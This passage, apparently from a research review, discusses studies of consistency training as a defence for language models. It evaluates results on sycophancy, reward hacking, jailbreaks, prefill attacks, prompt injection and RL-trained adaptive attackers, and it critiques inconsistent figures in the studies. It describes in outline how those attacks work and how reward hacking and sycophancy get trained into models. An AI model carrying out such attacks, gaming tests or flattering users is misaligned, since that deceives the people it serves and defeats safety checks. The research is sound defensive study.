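After ACT, the model still adopted 39% of harmful identities, and the result varied greatly from person to person. MLPCT eliminated identity adoption, but it also made the model's answers worse when the facts described harmless people. The average alignment score for those prompts fell from 90 to 60 out of 100.

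In a separate experiment, the position of the cue reversed the effect of training. The model had learned through BCT to stay calm when users kept rejecting its answers. When facts about five notorious people came before the question, this training raised the average alignment score from 52.6 to 62.5. When the same facts came after the question, it lowered the score from 77.8 to 48.0. The model therefore hadn't learned a general resistance to biographical cues. Gautam and colleagues suggest that it had learned to cooperate with users, and that facts placed at the end work more like an instruction to play a role.

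### Transfer between different threats

If consistency training teaches a model to ignore pressure in general, training against one problem should help with others. Gautam and colleagues tested three trained versions of Gemma 3 27B on sycophancy, jailbreaks, frustration and prefill attacks. In the frustration test, a user repeatedly rejects the model's answers without giving a reason, and a judge model rates the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. The prefill score is the increase in harmful compliance when an attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. The table shows their main comparison, and lower is better in every column.

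| Training | Sycophancy effect remaining | Jailbreak success | Frustration | Prefill effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| MLPCT on sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| BCT on jailbreaks | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| BCT on frustration | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Gautam and colleagues emphasise that BCT on jailbreaks lowered the sycophancy effect to 0.42, as mentioned earlier, while BCT on frustration raised jailbreak success from 0.49 to 0.87. They argue that training transfers when two problems need the same correction and backfires when they need opposite ones. A frustrated model should stay calm and keep helping, while a model facing a dangerous request should stop.

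The explanation is plausible, but it's unclear what the two numbers measure. An appendix to the paper gives 0.49 and 0.87 as rates of *refusing* harmful requests, where higher is safer, and calls the change a large improvement compared with a rise to 0.65 in a control model trained on ordinary instructions. The two accounts can't both be right. If the appendix is correct, jailbreak success fell to 0.13 and the transfer was helpful rather than harmful. In a post about the work, Gautam, Shah and colleagues repeat that frustration training made the model worse at refusing jailbreaks, but they give no separate figures to settle the matter.

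The 0.42 is also uncertain, because other entries in the same column don't match the detailed results. The column should contain the rate after training divided by the rate before. For MLPCT, the detailed results show a fall from 0.267 to 0.039, a ratio of 0.15, but the column lists 0.04, which looks like the rate after training. For BCT on frustration, the column lists 0.94, which implies a slight fall, but the appendix reports a slight rise from 30.9% to 33.0% on a set of eight cues.

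If 0.42 were also a plain rate, it would be higher than the untrained model's 0.267, and jailbreak training would have made sycophancy worse. The text of the paper and the post both describe an improvement, so this probably didn't happen. But the size of the improvement is unclear, which also weakens the earlier argument that BCT on sycophancy was undertrained, since that argument relied on BCT on jailbreaks reducing sycophancy more.

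Another odd result is that BCT on jailbreaks lowered frustration almost as much as training on frustration did, even though it didn't reduce jailbreak success at all. If the model had learned to resist misleading framings, it should have improved on jailbreaks first. A change in style might explain the pattern better, since the training targets were refusals, which are usually short and calm. Transfer to another problem is therefore weak evidence of a shared internal mechanism unless the training also worked on the original problem.

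The comparison covers only one base model and three training runs. Gautam and colleagues say they cherry-picked the strongest interventions for individual threats, so the table doesn't show how often transfer occurs in general.

### Replacing the model's reasoning

A reasoning model's final answer depends partly on the reasoning it has just written. Shah and colleagues used this to test whether BCT and ACT had changed the model's response to the prompt or mainly its reasoning. They took jailbreaks that had led an undefended model to produce compliant reasoning and a harmful answer, inserted that reasoning into a trained model's thinking section, and let the trained model write only the final answer.

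The ACT models almost always refused despite the inserted compliant reasoning. The BCT models often continued it and complied. In a variant on Qwen3-8B where the ACT model could extend the reasoning before answering, it typically continued in the same direction for a few hundred tokens, then changed course and refused.

Shah and colleagues conclude that ACT establishes the refusal before the reasoning begins. This fits ACT's loss, which applies at the end of the prompt, and the steering direction they found there. BCT trains the model on complete examples in which safe reasoning precedes a refusal. The model never has to refuse after compliant reasoning during training, so its refusal can come to depend on the reasoning.

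The test doesn't fully establish where ACT stores the refusal. Inserting text replaces the words in the reasoning, but the trained model still computes its own activations for them. ACT may have changed how the model processes harmful content wherever it appears, including in its own reasoning. Researchers could keep the inserted reasoning and also replace the activations at the end of the prompt with those from the undefended model. If the model then complied, the refusal would depend on the activations that were replaced.

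BCT's failure also has more than one possible explanation. The jailbreak's framing may still have its original effect on the prompt's activations, with the safe reasoning normally overriding it. Or BCT may have removed much of that effect, and the inserted reasoning restored it by stating that compliance was appropriate. The comparison would also be cleaner on prompts that both models refuse when they write their own reasoning, since BCT was already the weaker defence on some of these models.

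### Attacks that adapt to the defence

A fixed set of new prompts may miss wordings that still get past a defence, so Shah and colleagues trained a separate language model to attack each defended model, using reinforcement learning to reward successful attacks. A defence that recognised only familiar phrasings should do badly against this attacker, because it can keep searching for others.

ACT defended better than BCT against adaptive jailbreaks on four of five reasoning models and equally well on the fifth, GPT-OSS-20B. ACT was also the stronger defence on most models against prompt injection, in which text that the model is supposed to process, such as a document, contains an attacker's instructions. BCT defended Phi-4-reasoning better against these attacks, but the model's performance on ordinary tasks suffered. Neither method gave Gemma 4 E4B much protection.

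The methods sometimes ranked differently under fixed and adaptive attacks. On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT blocked more of the fixed prompt injections, but ACT was more robust once the attacker could adapt. So part of BCT's advantage on the fixed attacks was probably specific to those kinds of prompt.

Resistance to an adaptive attacker is good evidence that a defence is broad, but a model could also resist by refusing every elaborately framed request. The researchers checked that the defended models could still answer exam questions, which rarely resemble jailbreaks. Putting harmless requests into the same framings as the attacks would test whether the model can still tell a request apart from its framing.

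### When the clean behaviour is already bad

All of these tests assume that the model behaves well without the cue. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani instead fine-tuned models to misbehave before applying one of seven consistency training methods, including BCT and ACT. The table shows the average change in the rate of misbehaviour, in percentage points, over 20 runs for each combination.

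| Fault trained into the model | Change after ACT | Change after BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Passing tests without doing the task | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broad misalignment after narrow harmful training | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Relying on a misleading clue in restaurant reviews | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Sycophancy increased in 18 of the 20 ACT runs. The evidence of an increase is much weaker for BCT, because sycophancy fell in 7 of its 20 runs, which is compatible with no overall tendency.

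Africa and Mani attribute the difference between their results and those of Irpan and colleagues to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models that were seldom sycophantic on clean prompts. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, so their own responses to clean prompts were often sycophantic too, and consistency training reinforced this behavior.

This explanation doesn't fully account for the result. In their example, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and contains no claim to agree with. The cued prompt adds a user's wrong answer. If consistency training simply removed the effect of that answer, the model should have solved the problem. The first round of fine-tuning may have made the model inclined to praise and confirm on every prompt, in which case ACT would have copied an internal state that already favoured agreement.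 Probing the model's activations on the clean prompts for that state would test this.

If a fault is equally common on both prompts, the model counts as perfectly consistent, so researchers also need to measure how often the fault occurs on each prompt.

The risk seems lower for models that have already had assistant training. In Llama 3.1 models that had only been pretrained before the sycophantic fine-tuning, consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points. In the versions with assistant training, the average change was −0.2 points.

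To support their explanation that consistency training strengthens stable faults and weakens brittle ones, Africa and Mani compared how an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model responded to the same prompts. The responses differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. But this comparison measures how similarly two models misbehave, while the explanation depends on whether a single model misbehaves consistently when its prompt changes. A better test would reword each prompt many times before training, measure how often the fault persists, and check whether that frequency predicts whether consistency training strengthens or weakens the fault.
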